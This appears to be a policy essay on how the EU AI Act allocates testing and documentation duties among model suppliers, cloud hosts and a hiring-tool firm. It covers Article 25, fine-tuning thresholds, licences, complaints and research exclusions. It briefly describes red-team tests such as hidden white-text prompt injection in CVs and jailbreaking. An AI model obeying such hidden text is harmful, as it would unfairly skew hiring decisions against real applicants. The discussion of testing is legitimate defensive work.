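A firm that gets its model through a cloud company may have a contract with that company but not with the model's developer. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) recommends passing requests from one company to the next along the chain. This is more practical than asking every firm to find and contract with every supplier. But Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) largely leaves open what companies further up the chain owe each other, so the cloud company might agree to a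 test that the developer still forbids.

The firm can also rely on its supplier's documentation. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share the scope of their testing, average performance, known vulnerabilities and what tends to worsen performance. This would help the firm decide what to test. A low success rate for prompt injection in the supplier's tests would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show how the model handles a two-column CV in Italian with white text in the margin. Unlike the firm, the supplier usually doesn't know the product's instructions and data.

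An older version of OpenAI's business terms made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output suited their use. The same contract incorporated OpenAI's usage policies, so customers had to judge the model's suitability without an automatic right to run every test that might reveal a problem.

The last option is a model with downloadable weights. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, the firm could run all six tests on its own computers without asking permission, and it could keep the same version of the model for years. It would have to pay for the hardware and might have to accept a weaker model. It would also be unlikely to get much help from the developer, which may never learn that the firm exists. The developer would still legally owe the firm a written agreement, because Article 25(4) exempts many suppliers of free and open-source components but not suppliers of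 general-purpose models.

For this tool, a sensible approach would be to run the ordinary evaluations on the hosted model, ask the supplier for permission to test hidden instructions, and have a downloadable model ready in case it refuses. Testing only the downloadable model would not be enough if the firm sold a product that ran on Claude, because the two models could respond differently to the same CV.

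### How a supplier's terms move the burden

A company can take on the duties of a high-risk provider without building anything new. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose. Under *Article 25*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system.

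The original provider must normally help the new one. Since the omnibus, the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, warnings about known failures and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms might be enough. The employer would then keep all the public duties, lose its right to the documentation and probably be in breach of contract.

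This rule is defensible because the company behind a general chatbot can't prepare for every use a customer might invent, and an employer who ignores a clear warning has chosen the risk. It is harder to justify if the company also advertises its chatbot to recruiters. The exemption leaves in place the separate Article 53 duty to document general-purpose models for downstream providers, but that documentation describes the model in general and gives no right to attack it.

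OpenAI and Anthropic would probably struggle to use the exemption based on their current usage policies. Both companies allow hiring tools if a person reviews the results, so neither has clearly ruled out hiring uses.

The exemption appears in the paragraph on systems whose purpose has changed. Article 25(4), which would govern the Milan firm's agreement with its model supplier, has no such exemption. Schnurr argues that suppliers should nevertheless be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms, so that strict duties don't spread to companies that never meant to enter a high-risk market. A supplier that knew of the use and accepted it would still have to help.

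Without that last condition, every supplier could add the same sentence to its terms, keep serving hiring companies and leave Article 25(4) with almost no effect. Schnurr's proposal also suits companies that supply models. Microsoft is a member of CERRE, whose members gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views. The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question in practice, though courts would have the final say.

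### When the firm becomes the model's provider

The Milan firm might fine-tune its model by training it further on old CVs and job advertisements. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes fine-tuners from integrators, who build a model into a product. The firm would be both, but fine-tuning would rarely make it the provider of a general-purpose model with duties under Article 53.

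According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission (2025) set this threshold in guidelines published that July. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other models.

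Fine-tuning usually falls far below this threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), the firm would have to retrain it on more than about 5 trillion to cross the threshold. A collection of CVs and advertisements might contain 100 million tokens, which would take about 1/150,000 of the original computing power. Even above the threshold, the firm would have to document only its own modification.

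The threshold affects duties for models, not duties for high-risk systems, so the firm must meet Articles 9 and 15 even if it never changes the model.

A licence can make a company responsible for a model it has not modified. When a company builds another developer's model into a product for the EU, the original developer normally remains the model's provider. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that if the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the model into the EU as part of its product takes on the provider's duties.

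The Chinese company Tencent used such a licence for its downloadable model Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025. The licence does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. If the Milan firm sold a hiring tool in Italy that was based on this model, it would have no licence and would probably count as the model's provider. It would then have to document how the model was trained, although it would know only what was on the download page.

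Meta's April 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models, by contrast, withholds the licence for models that process images as well as text from companies based in the EU, but lets people there use products that contain them. A company in Boston could therefore sell a Llama-based hiring tool in Milan, where a local competitor could not build one. Because Meta allows the models to reach the EU through such products, it probably has not excluded the EU market clearly enough to pass its duties on.

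### Complaints and research exclusions

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the complaint must identify the model's provider, describe the facts and explain which rule the provider has broken.

A complaint to the AI Office under Article 89 of the EU AI Act is useful if a supplier refuses to provide documentation that the Act requires. It is less useful against a ban on jailbreaking, because the Act does not prohibit such bans. Even if the complaint is justified, Article 89 doesn't give the firm access to test the model while it waits for an answer. The AI Office could investigate and put pressure on the supplier, but the firm might have to postpone its launch.

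Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law, which keeps both exclusions.

The exclusions free researchers from duties under the AI Act, such as preparing the paperwork for a high-risk system, but they place no duty on the company that hosts the model. A university that jailbreaks Claude for a study may have no duties under the Act and still breach its contract with Anthropic.

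The exclusion for testing before launch does not cover trials in real conditions. If the Milan firm tried its tool on real job applicants, it would generally need their informed consent and a plan approved by the regulator. It could also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027. The firm would get expert advice there on which tests it needs, but the sandbox rules do not oblige the model's supplier to allow those tests.

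### The supplier's side

A large supplier has thousands of business customers and cannot supervise all their attacks on its safeguards. If all of them could jailbreak its model to test their own products, the supplier would find it even harder to tell tests from real attacks. Even honest customers might store successful jailbreaks carelessly, and the supplier would have no practical way to check.

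Requests for help also cost suppliers money to answer. Schnurr warns that suppliers could receive many broad or speculative requests, which would delay the legitimate ones. He argues that customers should be entitled only to what they need for a specific legal duty. Information about vulnerabilities is particularly sensitive because attackers could use it. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show it to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would check it without passing the details to every customer.

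These are good reasons to refuse a general right to jailbreak, but much weaker reasons to forbid the hidden-text test, which at worst gives an invented applicant an undeserved score. A supplier could allow such tests in its standard terms, provided customers attack only their own applications, use a registered test account and do not seek dangerous information. The supplier would not have to supervise each test, and its monitoring could still detect customers who made other kinds of requests.

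It makes more sense for the supplier or an authorised evaluator to test the model once for jailbreaks that could release dangerous information, and share the conclusions with everyone who builds on it. Those conclusions would not cover weaknesses that a customer introduces through its own instructions, data or fine-tuning, so a customer whose changes might weaken the model's refusals would still need the supplier's permission to test for that.
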